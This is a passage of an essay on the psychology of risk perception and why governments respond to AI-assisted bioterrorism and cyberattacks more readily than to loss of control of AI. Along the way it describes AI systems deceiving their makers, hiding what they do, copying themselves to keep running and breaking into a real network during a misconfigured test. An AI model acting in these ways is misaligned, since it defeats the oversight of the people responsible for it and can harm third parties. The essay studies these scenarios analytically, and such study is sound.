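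In *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel by Richard Preston, a disaffected scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Judith Miller and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 1998 that the book had alarmed Bill Clinton and that he had asked officials how plausible it was. He met a group of scientists that April, and in May he signed new directives on terrorism and announced that the government would stockpile medicines against a biological attack.

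The causal claim here is weaker than Kaplan's because Clinton had many other reasons to act. The Tokyo sarin attack had happened three years earlier. Iraq had admitted in 1995 to making biological weapons, and in December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. Clinton's staff were already working on terrorism policy. The novel may have made the subject more urgent to him personally, but it is hard to identify a measure that depended on it.

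In October 2023 the Associated Press reported that Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before signing his executive order on AI. The film's villain is an AI system that has escaped its makers and tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, told the AP that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

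Reed did not claim that the film caused the order. The White House had published principles for AI in 2022, and it announced voluntary commitments by the leading companies on 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas. According to the same report, Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard about voice cloning. The claim that the film influenced the order is the weakest of the three causal claims, and the only one about a story whose main danger is an AI system out of control. Even the order's clause on evasion of human control could as easily have come from the experts who advised on it.

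People retell these anecdotes because action followed. Reagan watched several hundred films as president, and nobody tells stories about the ones that changed nothing, so it is impossible to say how often a film moves a president to act. Kaplan and the reporters on Clinton do describe a useful sequence in which a story made a danger imaginable, the president asked experts whether it could happen, and they told him that it could.

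### Asteroids

The US Congress acted on the danger of asteroids although no one has ever seen one devastate a country. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres wide passed within twice the Moon's distance from Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The next year Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects faster. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not fund them.

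Then, in July 1994, about twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter over a week. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year ahead, and the public could see photographs of the dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. That same week, a House committee approved a provision asking NASA to plan how to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid more than a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size within a decade, and in 2011 it announced that it had done so. In 2005 Congress had set a more demanding target of finding 90 percent of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020.

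Congress first asked for a study four years before the comet hit, so the comet cannot have started the process. It probably sped the process up, because people had now watched an impact happen, though on another planet, where before they had only inferred impacts from craters and fossils. The response to asteroids is also hard to explain if people neglect dangers without an enemy, since an asteroid has no intentions.

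Other features made action easy. Astronomers could count the objects, calculate their orbits and estimate that one a kilometre wide hits the Earth every few hundred thousand years. Congress could therefore set a target and check whether NASA had met it. No industry stood to lose from the search, which cost NASA only about $4 million a year for much of the 2000s. Sunstein argues that availability feeds into a rough weighing of costs and benefits, so people may accept a precaution against a harm they cannot easily picture if its cost seems low. He was explaining why Europeans supported measures on climate change, but his argument fits asteroids well.

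The 2005 target shows how much the price mattered. It required a much more powerful survey, which Congress was slow to fund, and by the deadline astronomers had found only about 40 percent of the objects. Loss of control of AI is harder to measure, since nobody can list the systems that might escape or give an annual probability. It would also be more expensive to address, since strict controls would impose costs on some of the world's richest companies. The asteroid record shows that a government can act without a remembered disaster, but perhaps only when the danger is as easy to measure and as cheap to track as the asteroid threat was at first.

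### The most filmed disaster

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", showed machines turning on their makers, as did the later films *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Far more people can picture a murderous machine than a failed virus culture. If people judge risks by how easily they can imagine them, we would expect officials to worry more about losing control of AI than about bioterrorism.

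A common reply is that these films have the opposite effect, because they teach people to treat the danger as fiction. There is some evidence for this from climate change. Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change freezes the northern hemisphere within days. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. The evidence for AI is thinner. The "too far out" remark in Nathan and Hyams's interviews suggests that catastrophic risk sounds like fiction, but not that films are the reason.

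Reagan and Clinton each asked experts about a danger depicted in fiction, computer intrusion for Reagan and an engineered virus for Clinton, and the experts confirmed that it was real. The fiction did not discredit the danger for either president. A president who asks several leading AI researchers about loss of control may get several different answers. Disagreement among experts may therefore matter more than the films about it.

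Another reply is that the films mislead by showing robots that hate people, whereas the escaped agent in the opening example was only carrying on with its job. A survey of about a thousand people in Britain, published in 2019 by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, gives some support to the point about robots. When asked to explain AI, a quarter of those who answered talked about robots. An official who pictures robots may be reassured by a server hall because nothing in it could physically leave.

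But this reply does not apply to all fiction about AI. HAL, the computer in *2001*, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, partly so that it can complete its mission. The computer in *WarGames* has no body and no malice. Both are reasonably close to what researchers fear, and officials have had decades to learn from them.

The simulation heuristic offers a better answer than either. On Kahneman and Tversky's account, how likely an event seems depends on how easily a person can imagine the steps from the present to it, and a vivid ending does not supply those steps. *The Terminator* shows the war against the machines in detail but spends little time on how a defence computer came to start it. A viewer can remember every scene and still have no idea how the present could lead to that war. Premise 1 survives the objection if it is narrowed to say that a danger seems likely when people can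 imagine the path to it. The studies of the simulation heuristic did not test this explanation on films about AI. A simple direct test would be to show some people the ending and others the path, then ask both groups how likely the event is.

### Exercises for officials

A scenario exercise shows officials how a crisis could unfold. They receive news of it in stages and decide what to do at each one. In June 2001 a group of former officials and other public figures played the National Security Council in Dark Winter, an exercise on a smallpox attack, and its organisers later briefed the vice-president, Dick Cheney. NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency run similar exercises on asteroids. In the one held in April 2024, nearly a hundred participants had to respond to an imaginary object with a 72 percent chance of hitting the Earth in fourteen years.

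Exercises do not always lead to preparation. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Britain. It exposed serious gaps, but the government had not carried out many of the resulting recommendations when Covid-19 arrived.

Imagining an event can also make people too confident that it will happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios of those countries' futures. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent, so at least some of the estimates had to be too high. This is among the better evidence that experts, not only students, are swayed by what they have just imagined. An official who comes away from an exercise alarmed about AI has therefore not necessarily formed a more accurate view.

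The American government's AI exercises began with the threat from attackers. In June 2024 its cybersecurity agency held what it called the first federal tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. Exercises on losing control of AI have come mainly from outside government. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers in Cambridge helped to develop, players run rival states and companies as AI advances. Its organisers described 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, but they reported their own observations and did not measure whether players changed their estimates of the risk.

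The AI Futures Project, a small research group in California, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems deceive the company that made them and then kill almost everyone. The next month JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. But when Douthat asked whether the government might have to slow AI down, Vance answered with a worry that China would carry on if America paused.

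RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, described in a 2025 report, comes closest to a rehearsal for government. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks on infrastructure. They did not know at first whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system outside anyone's control was responsible. Much of their difficulty was in identifying the attacker, because the right response depended on it.

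## Dread and unfamiliarity

People can picture a danger clearly and still not fear it. Premise 2 of the argument is that feeling, above all dread, drives the demand for protection. Most of the evidence comes from research in the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

The psychometric method began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In 1969 Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident figures would show which risks people accept. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same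 benefit. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members considered most of the current risks unacceptably high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption.

### From ratings to dimensions

Researchers ask participants to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, from 1 to 7 on each of several scales. The 1978 study used nine scales, including how voluntary a risk is, how new it is, how well scientists understand it and how likely it is to kill. The researchers then enter the average ratings in a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale.

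Many of the columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to strike them as controllable and well known, so those three columns carry much the same information. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for replacing such overlapping columns with a smaller number of dimensions. With two dimensions, it approximates each rating, measured from the average of its column, as

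rating ≈ (*a* × dread) + (*b* × unfamiliarity)

Each hazard has its own scores for dread and unfamiliarity, and each scale has its own weights, *a* and *b*. The calculation finds the scores and weights that most closely reproduce the whole table. Researchers then name each dimension after the scales with the largest weights on it.

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), the best-known summary of this work, maps 81 hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards high on dread seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Those high on unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", seem new, unobservable, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. Some studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed.

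For lay participants, a hazard's position on this map predicted how risky they thought it was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Dread was by far the better predictor. Experts' judgements of risk instead followed the number of people a hazard kills in a year. League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

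These are correlations between averages. They show that the public wants stricter rules for the hazards it dreads more, but not that making someone dread a particular hazard would make her want stricter rules for it.

AI experts have no yearly death toll to judge risks by. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Officials who look to experts for a ranking that the public cannot supply will find little agreement among them.

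### Accidents as signals

Slovic also used the two dimensions to explain why some small accidents have large effects. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later deaths from cancer, but it did lasting damage to the whole nuclear industry.

Analysts often modelled the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^α, usually with α above 1, so that one accident with a hundred deaths counted for more than a hundred accidents with one death each. The formula gives a cost of zero when nobody dies. Slovic and colleagues thought it left out what people infer from an accident about future trouble. A train crash that kills dozens can change little because people understand railways, but a minor accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can alarm a whole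 country if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) addresses the same puzzle with a broader theory, in which psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public response to a hazard. Slovic's idea implies that even a harmless escape by an AI system should cause great alarm if loss of control is both dreaded and unfamiliar.

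### Placing the AI risks

The placements in this table are illustrative. They are based on applying the definition of each scale to a severe form of each danger, not on anyone's ratings.

| Scale | AI-assisted bioterrorism | AI-assisted cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dread** | | | |
| Uncontrollable | Medium: vaccines and quarantine help | Medium: operators can restore systems | High, by definition |
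| Felt as dreadful | High | Low to medium | High for human extinction, low for a stray program on a server |
| Catastrophic | High | Medium | High |
| Fatal | High | Low | High at the extreme, otherwise unclear |
| Involuntary | High | High | High for the public |
| **Unfamiliarity** | | | |
| New | Medium: an old weapon with new help | Low | High |
| Unobservable | High until people fall ill | Medium | High if the system hides what it does |
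| Delayed | Medium: days or weeks | Low | Possibly high |
| Unknown to those exposed | Medium | Low | High |
| Unknown to science | Medium | Low | High |

Loss of control is at least as dreadful as bioterrorism and less familiar. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) similarly assumes that AI in general is typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. If the psychometric findings apply to loss of control, we should expect the public to want it regulated more strictly than almost anything else.

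Cyberattack fits the theory even less well. It is the least dreaded and most familiar of the three risks, yet the American government imposed binding rules on pipelines after the Colonial Pipeline attack, which killed nobody. Governments have given loss of control the lowest priority of the three, although ranking them by dread would put it level with bioterrorism and well above cyberattack.

Loss of control over AI may be less dreadful than the table suggests. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) re-examined the psychometric scales and found that catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread still grouped together, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate dimension for half of the hazards. Loss of control over AI most clearly scores high on those last two scales. Its scores on the other three depend on whether people picture the end of humanity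 or a program that keeps running after someone tries to switch it off.

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rate seven digital hazards on nine scales. Malware, phishing and the theft of identities or passwords scored high on dread and low on unfamiliarity, while generative AI scored high on both. Yet the workers rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven. Across all seven hazards, people who felt more dread also saw more risk, while unfamiliarity made little difference.

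The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example, so the workers were not rating a system that had escaped its operators. None of the hazards received extreme dread scores. Still, the result shows that a technology can fall in the high-dread, high-unfamiliarity corner of the map even when people are not very alarmed by it.

Another reply is that the map may not be the right guide to how people respond to new dangers. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to compare 18 hazards directly instead of rating each on set scales. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suggested that such similarities shape reactions to new risks. After someone killed seven people around Chicago in 1982 by putting cyanide in Tylenol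 capsules, the public became wary of other over-the-counter medicines, but not of foods, which a poisoner could have tampered with just as easily.

On this view, AI-assisted bioterrorism belongs with terrorism and disease, and officials have long experience with both and whole agencies devoted to them. Loss of control would probably belong with technological accidents. This grouping would explain the order in which governments have acted, but the explanation would rest on remembered cases and the presence of an enemy, not on dread.

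### Feeling and rating

George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and two colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people respond to a risk both by judging how likely and how bad it is and by feeling fear or worry. A passenger may know that flying is safe and still be terrified. When judgement and feeling conflict, people often act on the feeling, which depends far more on how vivid the danger is, on past experience and on how soon the harm is due than on probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. Slides from Decision Research, Slovic's institute, describe the same insensitivity in toxicology, with many people thinking that if a large exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is bad, a small one is bad too.

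An official could tick 7 for "catastrophic" beside loss of control on a questionnaire and feel no dread. The answer would record the official's judgement of the risk, but without that feeling the official would give it low priority.

The distinction is not sharp, because the dread scale in the 1978 study asked specifically about gut reaction. But a questionnaire makes people think about a hazard for a minute, which may stir feelings they don't have on an ordinary working day. A larger problem is that, on Loewenstein's account, the feeling depends on vividness and experience. If loss of control doesn't frighten officials because they have never seen it and cannot picture it, premise 2 adds little to premise 1.

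Weber developed the idea in a 2006 article on why global warming "does not scare us (yet)". Most people know about climate change from statistics and forecasts, which do not frighten them as a flood or a ruined harvest would. In Hertwig's gambles, students who read the odds were more cautious than those who learned them by experience, which seems to conflict with Weber's account. But Hertwig's students had exact odds and had to choose between two options on the spot, whereas Weber was explaining why busy people don't act on a danger they know only from descriptions.

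Her account fits loss of control well, since until 2026 nearly all that officials knew about it came from reports and arguments. It fits AI-assisted bioterrorism almost as well, because nobody has experienced that either. Her account can explain why officials treat the two differently only by including the anthrax letters and past epidemics, which are again remembered cases.

Weber also described a single-action bias, in which people who take one step against a danger often feel relieved and take no more, even when several are needed. Farmers who adapted to climate change in one way, for instance, tended not to adopt further measures. Officials who fund research on controlling AI may feel the same relief. That would fit the ministerial answer of March 2026, which listed research programmes in response to a question about preparedness. But governments took many steps against biological attack,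 so the bias cannot fully explain why they treat the two risks differently.

### Is worry limited?

If people can worry about only so much at once, a familiar danger could crowd out a new one. Weber called this the finite pool of worry and cited Argentine farmers who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate.

Covid-19 was a large test of whether worry about one threat displaces worry about another. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their concern about climate change hardly fell during the pandemic, and they considered it a bigger threat than the virus. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and others reported that attention to climate change did drop as attention to Covid-19 rose, but that worry about one did not displace worry about the other.

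*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint that talk of human extinction draws concern away from present problems such as biased decisions. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its immediate harms, and others about its benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms.

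Participants worried more about biased decisions and lost jobs than about extinction, regardless of what they had read. According to the psychometric scales, extinction should have worried them more, because it is about as catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable as a hazard can be. Participants may have thought extinction very unlikely, in which case their ranking was reasonable, or they may have responded more strongly to more immediate risks.

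For government, the finding about attention matters more than the one about worry. It fits one researcher's comparison, in Nathan and Hyams's interviews, of lawmakers to overworked single parents. Lawmakers with no time to read about loss of control will neglect it, even if reading about it would worry them. Limited attention explains the low priority, but not why lawmakers spent the attention they had on misuse.

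### Large numbers

People may also be numb to the scale of a catastrophe. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, participants who had earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. On average, those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

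In the formula for the social cost of an accident, numbing means that the exponent α is below 1. If α were 0.5, a million deaths would weigh only a thousand times as much as one. An official who felt this way would see little difference between a very bad disaster and the end of humanity, yet that is the difference people who worry about losing control of AI most want officials to notice.

But an engineered epidemic could also kill millions, so numbing should weaken the response to bioterrorism as well as to loss of control of AI. Numbing could favour bioterrorism over loss of control only if people present the two risks differently. Advocates of biodefence can name the five people who died of anthrax in 2001, while people warning about loss of control have usually described a threat to all eight billion people without naming an actual victim.

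### Benefits that hide risks

People who like a technology tend to think it both useful and safe, and people who dislike it tend to think it neither. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, because people judge both usefulness and safety by their general feeling about the technology. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues told participants that the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power were high. Many then judged its risks to be lower, though they had learned nothing about them. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes the same inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit in studies of genetic engineering, nuclear energy and carbon capture. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) also found an inverse link between perceptions of AI's social value and its social risk.

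The link between perceived risk and benefit does not hold for everyone. The 1978 study found little systematic relationship between the risks and benefits that people saw in 30 activities and technologies. Slovic and colleagues describe a later study that may explain why. Some participants thought the most useful activities were the safest, whereas others thought that risk and benefit rose together. Averaging these groups could hide both patterns.

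*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements on what AI might do. Perceived benefit influenced how favourably they viewed each prospect more than perceived risk did, with standardised weights of 0.71 and −0.50. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. This last result is a reason for caution about premise 1, which concerns judgements of likelihood, because changing people's view of how likely something is may not change what they want done about it.

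The affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge things they like as less risky, can explain why loss of control gets less attention than misuse. Nobody expects benefits from a pathogen or a ransomware gang, so officials can be enthusiastic about AI and still be alarmed about its misuse. Loss of control, however, is a fault in the product they are enthusiastic about. The heuristic would also explain why the Italian workers found generative AI dreadful and unfamiliar but not very risky, if they liked the tools, though Carbone and colleagues did not measure perceived benefits. Yudkowsky's early lack of worry about AI closely fits this explanation.

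There is less evidence that officials think this way. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That might reflect the affect heuristic, but it might equally reflect a deliberate decision to accept some risk for the sake of growth and an advantage over China. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to give officials new information about AI's benefits alone and see whether their estimates of the risk fell.

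### Concern without priority

Ordinary people say they worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which about 60 percent express concern, and research that finds broad support for strong regulation. These findings fit the psychometric theory. But when their own organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

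An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which messages about AI would make people take political action, such as signing a petition. It included three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

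Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning organisations and a think tank, suggest two reasons for this. The one that fits the results better is that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The other, people's reluctance to think about their own death, can't be the main reason, since weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind. Government policy shows a similar gap between weapons and existential risk. But each theme had only three messages, so the wording could have had a large effect. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

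Fear of the end of the world does not generally make people passive. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Almost a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant considered one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risk such as unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was near rated the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme measures, such as spending a huge share of the national budget on it. Those who looked forward to the end were more willing to tolerate the risk but also supported extreme measures more, which the researchers found puzzling. Those who expected a god to bring about the end supported such measures less. The survey cannot show that the beliefs caused the responses, but it does not support the idea that people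 stop wanting protection from a danger if it is terrible enough.

The public's apparent calm may come partly from not noticing the relevant failures. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants readily recognised failures that showed in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that arose from its developers' earlier choices, such as how they collected data. The study was about everyday chatbots, but a tendency to evade control could also develop in training, long before users see any sign of it.

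Even when people see AI as dangerous, they don't always want less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to its hypothesis. They may have been thinking of rivals who might use it first, or they may have taken "risky" to mean "important". In either case, a high risk rating is poor evidence that someone wants restraint.

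Dread therefore counts against the psychological explanation more than it supports it. Premise 2 may well be true, but loss of control seems to have most of the features that people dread, so premise 6 is probably wrong on this point. Defenders of the explanation can still claim that people rate the danger as dreadful without feeling dread, and so give it low priority. Most versions of that claim depend on the lack of remembered or imaginable cases, which premise 1 already covers. The affect heuristic gives a separate reason why loss of control in particular should seem less dangerous than it is, but no one has yet shown that it governs what officials do.

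## Harm without an intending enemy

The presence of an enemy might explain why governments respond more readily to misuse, if dread does not. Premise 3 holds that harm moves people less when no one intended it. An agentless hazard is a danger no one intends, such as an accident, a disease or a side effect.

People easily confuse harm that no one intended with harm whose source is unknown, harm for which no one is to blame, or harm that comes from their own side. If a chemical plant leaks because its owner skipped repairs, he did not mean to poison the neighbours, but they can identify him and blame him. A four-year-old who sets fire to a house is easy to identify but hard to blame. The anthrax letters plainly had a sender who meant harm, but officials prepared for seven years against an enemy they could not identify. If the FBI was right when it named a culprit in 2008, he was a scientist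 at one of the Army's own laboratories.

When a company loses control of an AI system, no one intends the result. But officials can usually identify the company and may be able to blame it. They may also want the company to succeed.

### Gilbert and Sunstein

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a popular case for premise 3 in a *Los Angeles Times* essay, which he reprinted on his blog in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). Gilbert argued that people were not more alarmed about global warming because the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, offend moral feeling, are immediate and arrive suddenly. Unlike terrorism, global warming has none of these features. He noted that people worry more about anthrax than about influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. He also wrote that few people would be able to name the date if lightning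 had brought down two planes on a New York skyscraper.

Gilbert cited no experiments to support his guess about the lightning, but two events from the autumn of 2001 provide a rough test. In November, two months after the attacks on the World Trade Center, an airliner crashed in Queens, New York, and killed 265 people. Investigators found that it was an accident. The anthrax letters of that autumn killed far fewer people but had far more effect on federal policy. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because an enemy who has succeeded once may try again and look for gaps in the new defences, whereas a mechanical fault does not adapt to efforts to prevent it.

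Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, compared the same two dangers in more detail. The Iraq War had cost the United States more than it expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. He argued that the American reactions, like European support for climate measures, came from a rough weighing of costs and benefits. In his view, Americans thought that aggressive action against terrorism would soon make them safer at an acceptable cost, and that action on climate change would not. He held that this weighing was distorted by the availability heuristic, outrage, short-sightedness, and a tendency to ignore how unlikely a frightening event is.

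Outrage is the part of Sunstein's account closest to premise 3. But his comparison cannot show how much outrage mattered, because the attacks of 11 September were also recent, vivid and easy to remember. To isolate the effect of intention, researchers have to keep the harm the same and change only what people believe about its cause.

### Intention, human causes and inaction

Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes one experiment from Ames and Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), in which 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Those who read that he had made the bad investment on purpose rated the harm to the employees 39 percent higher than those who read that it was a mistake.

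In another experiment, 55 people read about a water shortage, briefly saw a list of the damage and estimated the total. The actual total was $2,862. The average estimate was $2,753 when no one had meant to cause the shortage and $5,120 when a man had deliberately diverted a river. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, people overestimated deliberate damage even when they could earn money by being accurate, and even when they could enter a separate sum to punish the culprit.

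The experiment with the chief executive isolates the effect of intention well, since the same man causes the same loss in both versions. The water experiment is harder to interpret because accounts of it differ. Scientific American describes the unintended version as an accidental diversion of the river, while the Association for Psychological Science describes it as a drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compared a deliberate human act with a natural event, and people might have given higher estimates for any human cause, even an unintended one. Thinking Slowly's *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post on the research, also describes a drought. It adds that in the studies where a person caused the harm in both versions, the wish to blame him largely accounted for the effect. The drought study could not test this explanation, because no one was to blame for the lack of rain.

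These results fit overreaction to misuse better than neglect of loss of control, because people judged the unintended damage almost correctly and exaggerated only the deliberate damage. Ames and Fiske suggest that exaggerating deliberate harms could still lead to neglect of others, since a government with a limited budget that overspends on deliberate harms has less to spend on the rest. Their participants were also judging damage that had already happened. An official thinking about loss of control has to judge whether it will happen at all, and intention might affect that judgement differently.

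Officials rarely take part in such experiments, but judges have. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gave 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 other people stories in which someone harms a victim either deliberately or by accident. All three groups rated the deliberate harm as more severe, although the victims suffered equally. Baez and colleagues concluded that legal expertise weakens some biases, partly because gruesome descriptions did not sway the judges and lawyers. But the three groups rated deliberate harm similarly, while the judges and lawyers rated accidental harm as less severe than the other participants did, so the gap between their two ratings was wider. If other officials respond in the same way, premise 3 may apply to them more strongly than to the public. Judges may be a special case, though,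 since criminal law requires them to consider intent.

In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that people judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans rather than nature had caused it. An oil spill can be an accident, so this result concerns human causation rather than intention. It suggests that an escaped AI system, which people built, would alarm officials more than a natural epidemic that does the same damage. Together with the experiments by Ames and Fiske, it also suggests that loss of control would alarm them less than a deliberate attack.

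People also distinguish between harm they cause by acting and harm they allow by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. Participants stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone concerned only with the child's survival should accept 9 in 10,000, but most participants gave a much lower figure. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 doubles the child's risk of death. Participants were even more reluctant when the vaccine endangered only a particular group of children, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children.

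Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for this preference for harmful inaction over harmful action. It can appear even when the intention is the same. In a scenario from the early research, a man wants his rival to fall ill from eating a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in the other he says nothing while the rival chooses it. Of 33 participants, 10 thought the recommendation was worse and none thought the silence was. *Omission bias* reports that a classic experiment from the same research was successfully replicated with 313 people.

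Critics have questioned whether people are generally reluctant to vaccinate. Omission bias may also be weaker in people who decide for others. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 people considered a flu that had a 10 percent chance of killing and a vaccine that had a 5 percent chance of doing so. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those who decided for themselves.

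Omission bias affects an official's willingness to act more than their belief in the danger. In the United States, a company can generally release an AI model without a licence. An official who allows the release has done nothing, even if the system later escapes, but one who blocks it is responsible for any benefit the public loses. By contrast, a company needs approval before selling a new drug, so an official who approves a harmful one has acted. A licensing law for AI could therefore change which decision feels safe without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. But omission bias does not explain why officials treat misuse and loss of control differently, since precautions against either require them to act.

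### Four ways to lose control

Some kinds of loss of control resemble an attack more than others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack as intentional, gradual loss of control as unintentional, and sudden loss of control as "variable" in intent. Chin lists six measures against intentional harm, including checks on customers and stronger cybersecurity, but only two against unintentional harm: better accountability and investigating the causes of failures. The longer list suggests that officials also act on misuse because they have more tools for it.

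A system that pursues its own aim comes closest to being an enemy. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the military overthrew the elected president. An official who hears that comparison will picture conspirators. But Chin says the AI system need only be competent enough to make and carry out the plans that lead to catastrophe, and need not intend anything. The agent in the opening example copied itself to keep the company's servers running, and any harm to other people would be a by-product.

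People judge harm somewhat less severely when it is a by-product than when it is direct. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports replications of this finding with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans. Yet people sometimes treat a side effect as intended. In a study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, discussed in *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, a person brings about a side effect on the environment. Most people said he acted intentionally if the effect was harmful, but not if it was helpful. People might likewise think a company intended harm if it released a system knowing that the system could escape.

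An accident in a misconfigured test is different. Suppose engineers ask an agent to break into a practice network but forget to cut off its internet access, and the agent breaks into a real company instead. The engineers are easy to identify and perhaps to blame, but nobody meant to attack the company. An official could accurately describe this as a setup error or as an AI system breaking into a business. Calling it a setup error leads to better checklists, while calling it a break-in by an AI system leads to questions about whether anyone can control the system. So it matters how people described the incidents of 2026.

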